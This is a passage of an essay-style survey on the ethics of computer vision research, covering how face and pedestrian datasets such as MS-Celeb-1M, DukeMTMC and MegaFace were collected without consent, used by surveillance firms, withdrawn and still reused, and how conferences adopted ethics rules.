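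Raman and colleagues also describe a data science assignment that resembles some impact statements. Students had to delete unusual patients from medical records before building a model of insurance risk. A discussion question asked them to consider the deleted patients, who might get worse predictions as a result. The students then continued with the smaller dataset, and an automatic grader scored their work. Under a heavy workload, they found it surprisingly easy to postpone their worries. Raman and colleagues call the emotional distance that helps researchers tolerate harms they see affect abstraction. Their evidence is their own memories, but the mechanism is believable and would keep even researchers who care silent.

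The best-known researcher who could not keep that distance from the uses of their work is Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast and very popular object detector. In 2018 Redmon and Ali Farhadi released *YOLOv3* as a technical report, which did not have to satisfy conference reviewers. They close by asking what people will do with these detectors now that they exist. They joke that the technology is in good hands, since many of the researchers work at Google and Facebook, then point out that the military is the other big funder. In a footnote, they disclose that the author was funded by the Office of Naval Research and Google. Redmon hoped that most people would use computer vision for things like counting zebras in a national park, but wrote that researchers must at least "consider the harm our work might be doing".

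In February 2020, during an online discussion of impact statements, Redmon wrote that he had stopped doing computer vision research because the military applications and privacy concerns had become impossible to ignore. His detector, YOLO, was a very general method, so his case suggests that people who work on object detection can foresee surveillance uses. His departure changed little, since other developers released YOLOv4 about two months later and kept extending the series. Yıldız and Kasım used YOLOv8 to crop millions of pictures of passers-by from street video.

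## How face and pedestrian datasets were gathered and challenged

Researchers have sometimes asked permission before taking people's pictures. Harvey (2022) recalls in *Creative Commons Biometrics* that FERET and PIE, another early face dataset, involved consent forms and photography fees. Adam Harvey is an artist and researcher in Berlin whose work led several institutions to take datasets offline.

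### From the studio to "the wild"

Posed studio portraits are a poor match for security footage. Between 2002 and 2004, researchers wrote software that collected captioned photographs from Yahoo News. In 2007, a group in Massachusetts turned part of that collection into Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of 13,233 images of 5,749 people. "In the wild" means that the researchers did not control the pose, light or expression, and in practice it also came to mean that they had not asked the people pictured for permission.

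Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, argues that this dataset's success normalized the practice. More than a dozen later datasets copied "in the wild" in their names, including datasets of families, makeup and ears.

Researchers also had a practical reason to collect images online. Google had trained a system on 200 million images of 8 million people, while the largest public training set in 2015 had about 500,000 images of some 10,000 celebrities. Most creators of the datasets described below defended their work partly as a way for universities to keep up with companies.

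Many of these datasets relied on Creative Commons licenses, which copyright owners use to let strangers reuse a work on certain conditions, such as giving credit or not making money from it. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. A father who licenses a picture of his child's birthday party has given permission to reuse the photograph, but the other children in it and their parents have not agreed to anything.

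NBC News reported in March 2019 that IBM had built a face dataset from a million Flickr photos. The next day, Creative Commons explained in *Use and Fair Use* that its licenses deal with copyright, which "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to settle questions of research ethics.

In *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law*, Levendowski is more hopeful about copyright, arguing that American fair use rules, which allow some copying without permission, may cover much of machine learning but not companies that copy profile pictures for face surveillance. This argument would mostly help people who took their own pictures, because someone in a friend's photograph usually has no copyright to enforce.

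### Following the citations

Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace wanted to know where such datasets ended up. Their project, MegaPixels (later Exposing.ai), worked as follows:

1. Take the paper that introduced a dataset and collect the papers that cite it, often hundreds or thousands.
2. Read each one to see whether its authors must have downloaded the images, for instance to train or test a system. Drop papers that mention the dataset in passing, borrow only a method, or use a model that somebody else had already trained.
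3. Put the remaining papers on a map, using the institutions that the authors list.
4. Read them again to see what kinds of organizations used the data.

This is a stricter test than a patent citation, but it finds only users who publish. It would miss a police force that downloads a dataset to try out a product, and a company's research paper does not prove that the company used the data in anything it sold.

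The five best-known cases are these:

| Dataset | Source of the pictures | Size | Taken offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnConstrained College Students | Telephoto camera on a Colorado campus, 2012–13 | Over 16,000 images, 1,732 people | April 2019 |
| Brainwash | Livestream from a San Francisco café, 2014 | 11,917 images | 2019 |
| DukeMTMC | Eight cameras on Duke University's campus, 2014 | Over 2 million frames, about 2,000 people | April 2019 |
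| MegaFace (later version) | Flickr | 4.7 million faces, 672,057 people | June 2020 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | The web | About 10 million images, nearly 100,000 people | Spring 2019 |

### MS-Celeb-1M

*MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) set the task of recognizing a million celebrities. The Microsoft researchers wanted software that could name the person in a picture as well as find similar faces, and they suggested image captioning and news video analysis as uses. They took names from Freebase, a public database of facts, and kept the million people mentioned most often on the web. For the top 100,000, they released about a hundred pictures each. They chose celebrities partly because they could share the pictures. They noted that security departments might have many labeled faces for criminal identification but could not release them.

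The Microsoft Celeb dataset used the word "celebrity" loosely. By Microsoft's own figures, more than 90 percent of the million people on its full list appeared in fewer than 30 documents on the web, so at least some of the 100,000 with pictures were probably about that obscure. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) identifies 798 journalists among those 100,000, with 69,219 images. The dataset had 107 pictures of the security expert Bruce Schneier and 104 of Laura Poitras, a filmmaker known for her work on mass surveillance. Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, was on the list of a million names, which other researchers were expected to use to find pictures themselves. One team with ties to the Chinese company SenseTime used that list to gather about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

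Microsoft's website limited its public face recognition data set to non-commercial research. Yet IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii had all used it, according to citations described in *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a 2019 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang. Microsoft researchers in Asia also used the pictures in a paper written with colleagues from China's military-run National University of Defense Technology.

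Microsoft took the site down after the Financial Times first reported on these users in April 2019. It said that the site was for academic purposes, that the employee who ran it had since left, and that "the research challenge is over." Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought it was more likely that lawyers had worried about European data protection law, which restricts the use of faces to identify people. Microsoft said it was not aware of any such problem. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer in the dataset, told the newspaper, "I am in no sense a public person," and Microsoft's explanations did not address complaints like his.

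### DukeMTMC

On one day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University recorded 85 minutes of video from each of eight cameras around the campus chapel, timed to catch students walking between classes. They published the data in 2016 to give tracking researchers a large, realistic test and a common way to score their results. The US Army and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the work.

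Chinese researchers were the heaviest users, with 143 (48 percent) of the citations that Harvey and LaPlace verified. American researchers had 57. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) lists papers from Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision, CloudWalk and two Chinese military universities, as well as Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security.

The press coverage prompted Duke's Institutional Review Board, the committee that must approve research on human subjects, to investigate. According to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the investigation found that the board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request, but the researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Duke shut the site on April 25, 2019, citing this breach.

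Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologized in a 2019 letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, titled *Video analysis research at Duke*. Tomasi took full responsibility and admitted failing to consult the board at critical points. Tomasi also defended the project, writing that the team had put posters at every entrance to the area with an address for anyone who wanted their data erased, and that nobody wrote. Tomasi added that he had never worked on face recognition, and described the research as analyzing the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other."

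I believe Tomasi was sincere, but the description is incomplete. The project tracked only people, and the dataset's creators named surveillance and security applications in a 2017 follow-up paper. In this case, the wording became more abstract after the criticism, when a general description was most useful.

The posters are also a weak way to get consent. Students late for class may not read a poster, and few who did would guess that their pictures could reach a Chinese military university. Researchers at ETH Zurich also put up signs when they filmed people outside the university's main building. In the published video, Harvey saw a student give one of the cameras the middle finger and walk away.

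Duke faulted the researchers for where they filmed and how they shared the data. They would have complied with the review board's terms if they had filmed the same students indoors and sent the video to anyone who requested it. The board did not object to tracking people from camera to camera. In The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019), a university spokesman adds that the outdoor campus is a public space where anyone may photograph anyone else.

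### MegaFace

Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released links to 100 million of the site's photos and videos in 2014. The creators called the collection "free and legal to use." They used links so that a photo would disappear from the collection if its owner deleted it. In 2015 a University of Washington team downloaded pictures containing a million faces from the collection and distributed copies, which remained available even if the owners deleted the originals.

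Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) built the dataset in *The MegaFace Benchmark* to include as many different people as possible. Their software went through about 500,000 Flickr accounts, taking the first photo from each with a large enough face, then went around again for the second. If a photo showed several faces, the software took them all, because the researchers assumed that people rarely appear twice in one picture. The paper covers permission in part of a sentence, which states that the photos had Creative Commons licenses "and hence can be released for research."

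The team was open about what the benchmark was for. They pointed out that face recognition had failed to help police find the Boston Marathon bombing suspect, and asked whether phones could tell their owners from everyone else on the planet. The University of Washington's press release, *How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers* (2016), describes police searching images from a subway platform for a suspect. It also reports that Google's system was nearly perfect on small tests, but its accuracy fell to 75 percent when it had to pick the right face out of a million. The table above lists a later version of MegaFace, made for training.

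More than 300 research groups were using MegaFace by 2016. The journalist Kashmir Hill obtained the university's records of download requests, which include the kind of user who does not appear in citations. Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) lists Europol, the Danish and Turkish police and Hoan Ton-That of Clearview AI among the requesters, though a request does not show what anyone did with the pictures.

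Users had to promise to use the dataset only for noncommercial research and education. Neither that promise nor the photographers' own conditions had much effect. Harvey found that 69 percent of the photos carried licenses that barred commercial use. All of them required credit, which the dataset did not give. However, naming the photographers could have helped people identify the children in the photos.

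Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of the New York Times showed how easily photos in the MegaFace dataset could be traced to the people in them. Their investigation, *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, is reproduced in full on the website of IGPA, a University of Illinois institute. Each photo had a number that led back to the Flickr account it came from. The researchers had kept these numbers out of respect for the photos' licenses. The reporters used one to find Chloe Papa, by then 19, whose mother had uploaded childhood pictures in 2005. "I wish they would have asked me first," Papa told them. Nick Alt, who had deliberately chosen a noncommercial license, felt like "a schmuck" for having posted his pictures. A web developer in Illinois thought people should expect anything they post publicly to end up in such collections.

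Illinois is one of the few places where people whose photos were in face datasets had a legal claim. Its 2008 biometric privacy law forbids private companies to scan a face without consent and allows damages of $1,000 per use, or $5,000 if the use was reckless. Reporters estimated that MegaFace included between 6,000 and 13,000 people from the state. The University of Washington answered that all uses of the photos in its database were lawful and that the Illinois law did not apply to a public university. SenseTime said it had used MegaFace only for academic purposes, explaining that researchers need to test on the same data to compare results.

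The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, eight months after the investigation. Its reasons were that the challenge had ended and that maintaining the platform would be too burdensome.

### Brainwash and the Colorado students

A Stanford researcher used the livestream of a café called Brainwash to build a dataset for detecting heads. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology later used the dataset in several projects. Stanford took it down at the request of one of the related study's authors and said it was committed to protecting privacy. Harvey notes that, unlike Tomasi, the Stanford researchers never apologized.

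To build the UnConstrained College Students dataset, faculty at the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus pointed a camera with an 800-millimeter lens out of an office window and set it to photograph students between classes, who had no way of knowing. The funders included IARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the military's Special Operations Command, and the university's website linked the researchers to IARPA's Janus program. According to IAPP's *Students photographed for facial-recognition study*, the researchers and the university said that no personal information was involved.

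Ethics boards had approved the Duke, Stanford and Colorado projects, according to Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019). Colorado's approval is the most surprising because secrecy was part of the method there. It suggests that the people responsible for protecting research subjects, and not only computer vision researchers, tolerated this kind of collection.

### Photographs that governments already hold

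Government testers had access to face photographs that universities lacked. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues mention earlier NIST tests on visa photographs, mugshots and laboratory pictures, in which systems recognized 90 percent of faces among 1.6 million people. They turned to Flickr partly because they considered such pictures much easier to recognize than ordinary snapshots.

Visa applicants and people under arrest can't decline to be photographed, so their pictures can hardly be called consensual. In defense of testing on these pictures, the agencies already have them, and NIST runs the companies' software itself, so it doesn't have to share the pictures. An agency that buys face recognition without testing it on realistic records may also arrest the wrong people.

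In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, Dulhanty and Wong (2020) note that Black and Hispanic people are overrepresented in American mugshot collections, so police search for them more often as face recognition systems improve.

### Recognizing ethnic groups

Tomasi could defend tracking methods by saying they work on cars and fish, but that defense is much harder to make for software that sorts faces by ethnicity. The best-known dispute concerns a paper on recognizing Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces, published in a Wiley journal. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, began pressing for its retraction in 2019.

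Wiley at first stood by the paper. In a statement quoted in Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*, the publisher said it knew about the persecution of the Uyghurs but that the article concerned "a specific technology and not an application of that technology." This general-purpose view is least convincing for a system that labels people as Uyghur. Such a system has some harmless uses, such as checking whether other software works equally well for everyone, but far fewer than an object detector.

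Ethnic labels also appear in research meant to reduce bias. Racial Faces in the Wild divided people from MS-Celeb-1M into four racial groups so that others could compare error rates, using software from Megvii, one of the companies that supplied Xinjiang. Harvey also criticizes a SenseTime paper for inferring traits such as narrow eyes and nose size. Those traits resemble standard labels in CelebA, a public face dataset, so the paper may have been reporting a standard test in the field. That would be less sinister than Harvey's explanation, but it would be a good example of normalization.

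Other publishers did retract papers. The engineering society IEEE withdrew a study based on the same kind of database of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, IEEE did so because the database had been deleted and the authors did not answer when asked about consent.

Most of the wider campaign concerned genetics. In August 2021 the editors of one journal retracted a study of faces and DNA from 612 people in Tumxuk, a city in Xinjiang. They explained in a notice, quoted by For Better Science (2021), that the authors' documents did not show that the work met ethical standards. Over about five years, Moreau and a few other researchers raised concerns about 96 papers, and publishers retracted 12. One journal acted in three months, which was unusually fast.

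Critics objected to the purpose of the research, but the publishers' responses were about consent. This is understandable, because editors can ask for paperwork but have no agreed rule about which purposes are unacceptable. A team with complete paperwork could therefore publish the same method. A reader of Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020) pointed out that paperwork may mean little in Xinjiang, because people there are in no position to refuse. UHRP's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* describes a study that a journal retracted in 2023 for lack of appropriate ethical approval, although a university ethics committee in Xinjiang had approved it.

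### What being in a dataset does to a person

People may object to being in a training set because of privacy, or because the system might then recognize them more easily. Dulhanty and Wong tested the second concern on ArcFace, a leading open-source face recognition system, using a version trained on 5.2 million images of 93,431 people from MS-Celeb-1M. They picked 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not, with 50 photos of each. They added one photo of a person to a million MegaFace faces, searched for it with each of that person's other 49 photos, and repeated this for every photo.

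| Correct first match | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Men | 78.5% | 77.3% |
| Women | 80.9% | 74.2% |

The face recognition system identified people in its training data four percentage points more accurately than people who were not, and nearly all of the difference came from women. Dulhanty and Wong call the result modest but troubling, since none of the seven major open-source training sets they reviewed was collected with informed consent.

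The true effect could be smaller. The test and training photos both came from the web and showed famous people, so the system may have seen some of the test photos before. The people in the training data may also have been more famous, with clearer pictures. The researchers tested only one system and plan to test more.

The right-hand column seems more important to me. The system recognized about three-quarters of the people who weren't in its training data, so being left out does little to protect people from being recognized. Consent matters mainly because people have a claim over how their faces are used, and much less because refusing it prevents recognition.

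### Collecting with consent

Researchers can ask people for consent before using their images. In 2025 Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI presented the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to the use of their pictures, were paid and can withdraw. Developers can use the images to check whether a model works equally well for different groups.

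A benchmark for checking models can be small, but the version of MS-Celeb-1M used to train ArcFace had 500 times as many images. Paying each of its 93,431 people $20 would cost about $1.9 million, not counting the cost of recruiting and photographing them. Microsoft could have afforded that, but few university laboratories could. FERET cost about $5,400 a person, though it began before digital cameras were common.

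In a 2023 talk covered in Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, Harvey said that researchers who asked for permission sometimes included people who had not given it. Even if all 93,431 people in the dataset had consented, the police could still use the resulting system to search for everyone else.

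## What happened after datasets were withdrawn

Withdrawing a dataset can prevent people without a copy from getting one, and it can signal that using existing copies is no longer acceptable. Creators can do one without the other. If they put a warning beside a working download link, they discourage use but leave the data available. If they take down the website without explanation, they remove one source of the data but don't tell people with copies to stop using them. In the spring of 2019, Microsoft and the Duke University researchers simply took down the websites for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC.

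### Counting the uses

To measure what followed, Peng and colleagues chose DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the most cited of the withdrawn datasets in a list of 54 face and person recognition datasets, and added Labeled Faces in the Wild to cover a longer history. Papers that use a derivative often cite only the derivative, so the team collected papers citing either an original dataset or one of its better-known derivatives. They found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled a fifth of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and 400 for Labeled Faces in the Wild, spread across the years of publication, for a total of 946 different papers. Kenny Peng read the sample and recorded which version of the data, if any, each paper used.

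The table shows the uses in sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals.

| Version used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Trained models | 0 | 26 |
| Total in the sample | 73 | 54 |
| Total multiplied by five | 365 | 270 |

The last row is a rough estimate of the uses in all the papers collected, and sampling error could shift either number by up to about 70. The rows count uses, so a paper that used two versions may appear twice. But the team treats its results as lower bounds, because it could not find every derivative and the index it searched doesn't list every paper. An earlier blog post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, had found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, some of them at CVPR.

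Researchers who published in 2020, though, may have finished their experiments before April 2019 and spent a year getting the paper through review, or they may not have heard about the withdrawal. The count shows that use did not stop quickly, but it cannot distinguish researchers who ignored the withdrawal from those who never heard about it.

### Copies, scripts and trained models

Cutting off access worked better for DukeMTMC than the total suggests. Peng and colleagues could not find the original video anywhere, and only one sampled paper from 2020 used it. But the two most popular derivatives, made of pictures cropped from the video, could still be downloaded. The makers of another derivative, in which each person is partly hidden, had taken it down but left up the script that produces it from the crops, so anyone with the crops could make it again.

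Microsoft's dataset had spread further. The original was still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org, two sites that preserve files. Dulhanty and Wong recount that a group at Imperial College London also offered a cleaned version as training data for a challenge at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), a sister conference of CVPR. Four more derivative datasets containing Microsoft's pictures were available, though one required an email to its makers.

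Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including 35 datasets and six families of trained models. Twenty-one enabled a new application, such as recognizing people in face masks. Seven added labels for traits such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Ten others only cleaned, cropped or aligned the pictures. Some derivatives, such as Racial Faces in the Wild, had purposes that critics of face recognition might support. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data for studying bias, lists another, BUPT Faces.

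Trained models are harder to recall than copies of the dataset, because a developer can use a model without seeing the dataset or its license. The team had found models trained on MS-Celeb-1M in 21 GitHub repositories, and 20 of those repositories still offered them.

### What became of the licenses

Microsoft's license allowed only non-commercial research and forbade anyone to distribute the data or its derivatives. Four of the seven derivative datasets that Peng and colleagues checked carried a non-commercial term, but only three of the 21 repositories of trained models did. Of the other 18 repositories, nine had standard software licenses that permit commercial use and nine had no license. Peng and colleagues describe all 18 as released under commercial licenses, which is too strong for the nine without one. A missing license doesn't give companies permission to use a model, though it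 probably doesn't stop them in practice.

All four DukeMTMC derivatives that the team checked kept the non-commercial term. DukeMTMC had a Creative Commons license that lets people share and adapt the data as long as adaptations carry the same conditions. This preserved the term but also allowed people to make more copies. A police force could use the data without breaking the term, because government use is not commercial.

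It is unclear whether a data license extends to a model trained on the data. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which developers asked about this. One reply was that nearly everyone assumes licenses do not extend to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did." Representatives of Keras and PyTorch, two popular tools for building neural networks, thought that using such models was generally all right but would not give an official answer. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and 14 discussions cannot show how many companies act on this assumption.

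The withdrawals made matters worse in one respect, because taking down the websites also removed the licenses. The team could find Microsoft's license only in a web archive.

### From tracking to re-identification

The Duke researchers released their video with a box around each person and an identity number that stayed the same across cameras. They designed their scoring for uses where keeping track of identities matters, such as "sports, security, or surveillance." In 2017, others turned the video into a re-identification benchmark. The counts below come from three papers that use the benchmark: *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) and *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026).

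1. Cut out the pictures inside the boxes. The finished benchmark has 36,411 of them.
2. Set aside 702 people, with 16,522 pictures, for training.
3. Take another 702 people for testing, and use 2,228 of their pictures as queries.
4. Put 17,661 pictures in the gallery. They show 1,110 people, so 408 of them are there only as wrong answers.
5. Score a system on how often it ranks the right person first.

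The derivative benchmark has the same form as Market-1501, so a team that had tested a method on one could test it on the other with little extra work. Among the papers Peng and colleagues sampled, 142 used the derivative and 14 used the original. The Duke website had kept a very incomplete list of derivatives, so the creators knew about some of what people were making from their video.

Other researchers then built on the benchmark, adding short video clips and labels for people's attributes. By the time Duke took down the original, people working on re-identification hardly needed it.

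### What signal the withdrawals sent

Microsoft said the research challenge was over, which gave nobody an ethical reason to stop using the pictures. Duke's Carlo Tomasi gave a reason in the student newspaper, but visitors to the dataset's web address got an error message. Neither Microsoft nor the Duke researchers asked people to stop using the data. These withdrawals were not unusual. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which came without any explanation.

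Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts by people looking for copies. One student writing a thesis on re-identification was stuck because the papers on the subject all used DukeMTMC. Another person mentioned the privacy investigation, then asked where else to download the data. A clearer explanation of the withdrawal might have helped the student, but the second person already knew the reason for it.

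The creators of Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures, were much more direct. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies after critics found offensive labels in it. It is unknown whether this worked better. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a large web-scraped collection, cites the Princeton study as evidence that researchers kept using Tiny Images, but the third dataset in that study was Labeled Faces in the Wild, not Tiny Images.

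The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild never withdrew it. In 2019 they added a notice to its website saying that nobody should use it to conclude that a system is fit for commercial purposes. By then it had become a commercial benchmark. Companies had submitted 3 of the 38 results added to the site before 2014, and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems being advertised with their scores on the dataset.

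Some researchers do respect withdrawals. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a benchmark built from 30 years of computer vision tasks, removed every dataset known to have been withdrawn and promised to drop any that creators withdrew later. It kept the face datasets that had not been withdrawn.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

More than six years after the withdrawal, researchers were still using DukeMTMC. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025) measures how much clothing and other attributes help a system recognize someone. It uses DukeMTMC because only that dataset and Market-1501 have usable attribute labels. Labels that other people added to DukeMTMC's cropped images thus gave researchers a reason to keep using them.

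*Person Re-ID in 2025* tests models on nine datasets and lists DukeMTMC-ReID under the heading "Large-Scale Surveillance Datasets". The description mentions Duke's campus, the eight cameras and the challenging lighting, but not the withdrawal. *From Calibration to Refinement* states that the dataset "is used only for evaluation and is not public", without giving a reason. A paper from September 2026, *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification*, calls DukeMTMC-ReID one of two "widely used" benchmarks.

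Researchers can do without a withdrawn dataset. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports its standard tests and comparisons with leading methods on Market-1501, MSMT17 and CUHK03. The few papers cited here show that some researchers still use withdrawn datasets, but not how common this is.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 count. The nearest attempt is *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), which searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets and found repositories for cleaning the data but no machine learning system that used it. This doesn't establish a decline from the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found, because the methods differ. Peng and colleagues searched for particular face recognition models and then checked which data they were trained on. A search for "MS-Celeb-1M" can easily miss a model trained on that dataset but named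 ArcFace.

The same problem makes MS-Celeb-1M harder to trace than DukeMTMC in recent papers. Its derivatives have names such as MS1MV2, and seven of the sampled papers did not identify which cleaned version they had used.

### What conferences forbid

In 2020 a NeurIPS reviewer noticed that a submission on re-identification relied heavily on DukeMTMC, a dataset withdrawn the year before. According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of the paper, an ethics panel advised that no accepted paper should use the dataset, and reviewers who had liked the submission lowered their scores. The authors replied that they needed to compare their results with papers at that year's CVPR that had used it. The area chair, who oversees a paper's review, thought rejection would be unfair. The conference accepted the paper on condition that the authors remove all DukeMTMC results, state that nobody should use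 the dataset, and reproduce their findings on other data.

NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of a second re-identification paper sets the same conditions. The area chair also urged the team to write that surveillance is the typical goal of such systems. Both teams complied and NeurIPS published both papers, which suggests the comparison was not so necessary. All four reviewers of the second paper were favorable after the authors' reply, and the conditions came only from a separate ethics review, which gives the field-norm view some support.

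NeurIPS has since added to its Code of Ethics the principle that authors should not use datasets that the original creators took down, except to audit or criticize them. The code links to a list of such datasets.

CVPR has been less strict. It added an entry on withdrawn datasets to its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021) eight days before the paper deadline for the 2022 conference. CVPR told reviewers to flag any use of a withdrawn dataset and examine it closely, but not to treat it as grounds for rejection in itself. It also barred them from demanding a comparison on such a dataset unless they had consulted the organizers. In the 2026 version, this ban has no exception. The ban may matter more than it seems to, since benchmarks stay in use partly because reviewers ask why a paper left them out.

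By 2023, CVPR was also telling authors that they should not use DukeMTMC-ReID in submissions, and ICCV's *Ethics Guidelines* had the same sentence that year. The CVPR 2026 author instructions repeat it, but an FAQ answer on the same page allows withdrawn datasets if, for example, authors cannot make a fair comparison any other way and explain this in detail.

The rules have other gaps. They bind only people who submit to these conferences, and they mention datasets but not the models trained on them. They depend on whether the creators withdrew the data, not on whether the people in it consented. Market-1501, which shows people filmed at Tsinghua University in Beijing, remains a standard benchmark. When a popular dataset's ethics approval is unclear, CVPR only encourages authors to discuss the matter. Teams can therefore keep their benchmarks in use by ignoring criticism instead of withdrawing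 the data.

### The case against deletion

Critics of face datasets have warned against removing them entirely. Peng and colleagues quote Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who wrote a well-known critique of the labels in training data. Deleting a dataset does not change the systems already trained on it, and Crawford and Paglen argue that researchers need to be able to study the data if those systems are in everyday use.

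*Multimodal datasets* similarly argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often "a step backwards", because the underlying problems remain and outsiders can no longer examine them. Abeba Birhane co-wrote both this paper and the earlier critique that led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. Instead of deletion, the paper recommends a license restricting use outside research. Its objection to deletion is good, but the license looks like a weak remedy given that 18 repositories dropped Microsoft's non-commercial term.

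Deletion would prevent research such as Dulhanty and Wong's experiment, which tested whether being in the training data makes a person easier to recognize. They needed a system trained on a known list of faces, and used Imperial College's derivative of MS-Celeb-1M for this limited purpose. If every copy had been deleted, they could not have run the test on that system, while companies would have kept the models they had already trained.

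This supports keeping a copy somewhere, but it is a much weaker argument for letting anybody download one. An archive could lend the data to auditors who apply, much as NeurIPS exempts audits from its rule. The people in the pictures would still have no say, and some might prefer that nobody kept pictures of their faces.

### Proposed remedies

The table compares the main proposals from Peng and colleagues by what they might have changed in 2019.

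| Remedy | What it might have changed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A notice asking people to stop and delete their copies | Use by people who hadn't heard | People who knew and wanted the data anyway |
| A permanent record with the dataset's status, license and derivatives | The lost licenses and vague citations | Derivatives that nobody registers |
| A license that explicitly covers trained models | The assumption that data licenses don't reach models | Violations that nobody pursues |
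| Access on request, case by case | How widely the first copies spread | Copies that approved users pass on |
| Conference rules, with checks | Papers at those conferences | Companies, police forces and other journals |

Posting a notice is the easiest step to take when withdrawing a dataset, and there is little excuse for leaving it out. But researchers go on citing retracted scientific papers for years, partly because the retraction doesn't appear everywhere the paper does, and dataset notices have the same limitation. To work, a notice would have to appear beside every derivative of the dataset, and the creators usually don't control those pages.

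Permanent records would make withdrawn datasets easier to track, but none of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined was in a shared repository or had a permanent identifier of the kind that journal articles have. Only 6 of 60 sampled papers stated where to get the data. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that withdrawn "zombie datasets" also survive inside other datasets, where a search for the original name won't find them.

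NeurIPS has begun to require records of this kind. Researchers who submit a dataset to its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets must host it with a machine-readable description, and must now also report how they made it, its limits and its intended use (NeurIPS, 2026). Such a record would have preserved Microsoft's license. But the requirement applies to new submissions, so it doesn't cover the pictures cropped from Duke's video in 2017.

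Granting access on request would probably have done the most to limit the datasets' spread, but it also requires the most work from creators. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that they already get too little credit for their work and that having to look after a dataset for years would discourage them further. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that conferences reward the work better.

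Someone also has to maintain the records of withdrawn datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* reproduces, as an example of a good warning, a notice on Papers With Code that researchers should not use Tiny Images, but Papers With Code shut down in 2025.

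## What ethics statements and ethics review change

Besides setting rules on withdrawn datasets, the large machine learning conferences have since 2020 asked authors about the harm their work might do. They also let reviewers raise an ethics flag, which formally marks a submission as raising an ethical concern. If surveillance is as normalized as the critics believe, reviewers accept it too, so these requirements should change what papers say much more than what researchers do. Most of the evidence fits that prediction, but it comes almost entirely from finished, public papers.

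### From impact statements to checklists

Before 2020, influential machine learning papers hardly ever mentioned harm. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The papers often presented performance, generality, efficiency and novelty as strengths. Fifteen percent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed how the work might do harm. Highly cited papers tend to present general methods, so applied papers might have discussed these topics more often.

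In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring each paper to state its broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. An online post, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quotes a further clause that allowed the organizers to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. Technical reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

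*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Only 185 teams (10 percent) in effect declined to write one, for instance by writing "not applicable", although the organizers had said that teams with very theoretical work could do this. Even among theory papers, 75 percent included a statement. Evidently, a rule can quickly change what papers contain.

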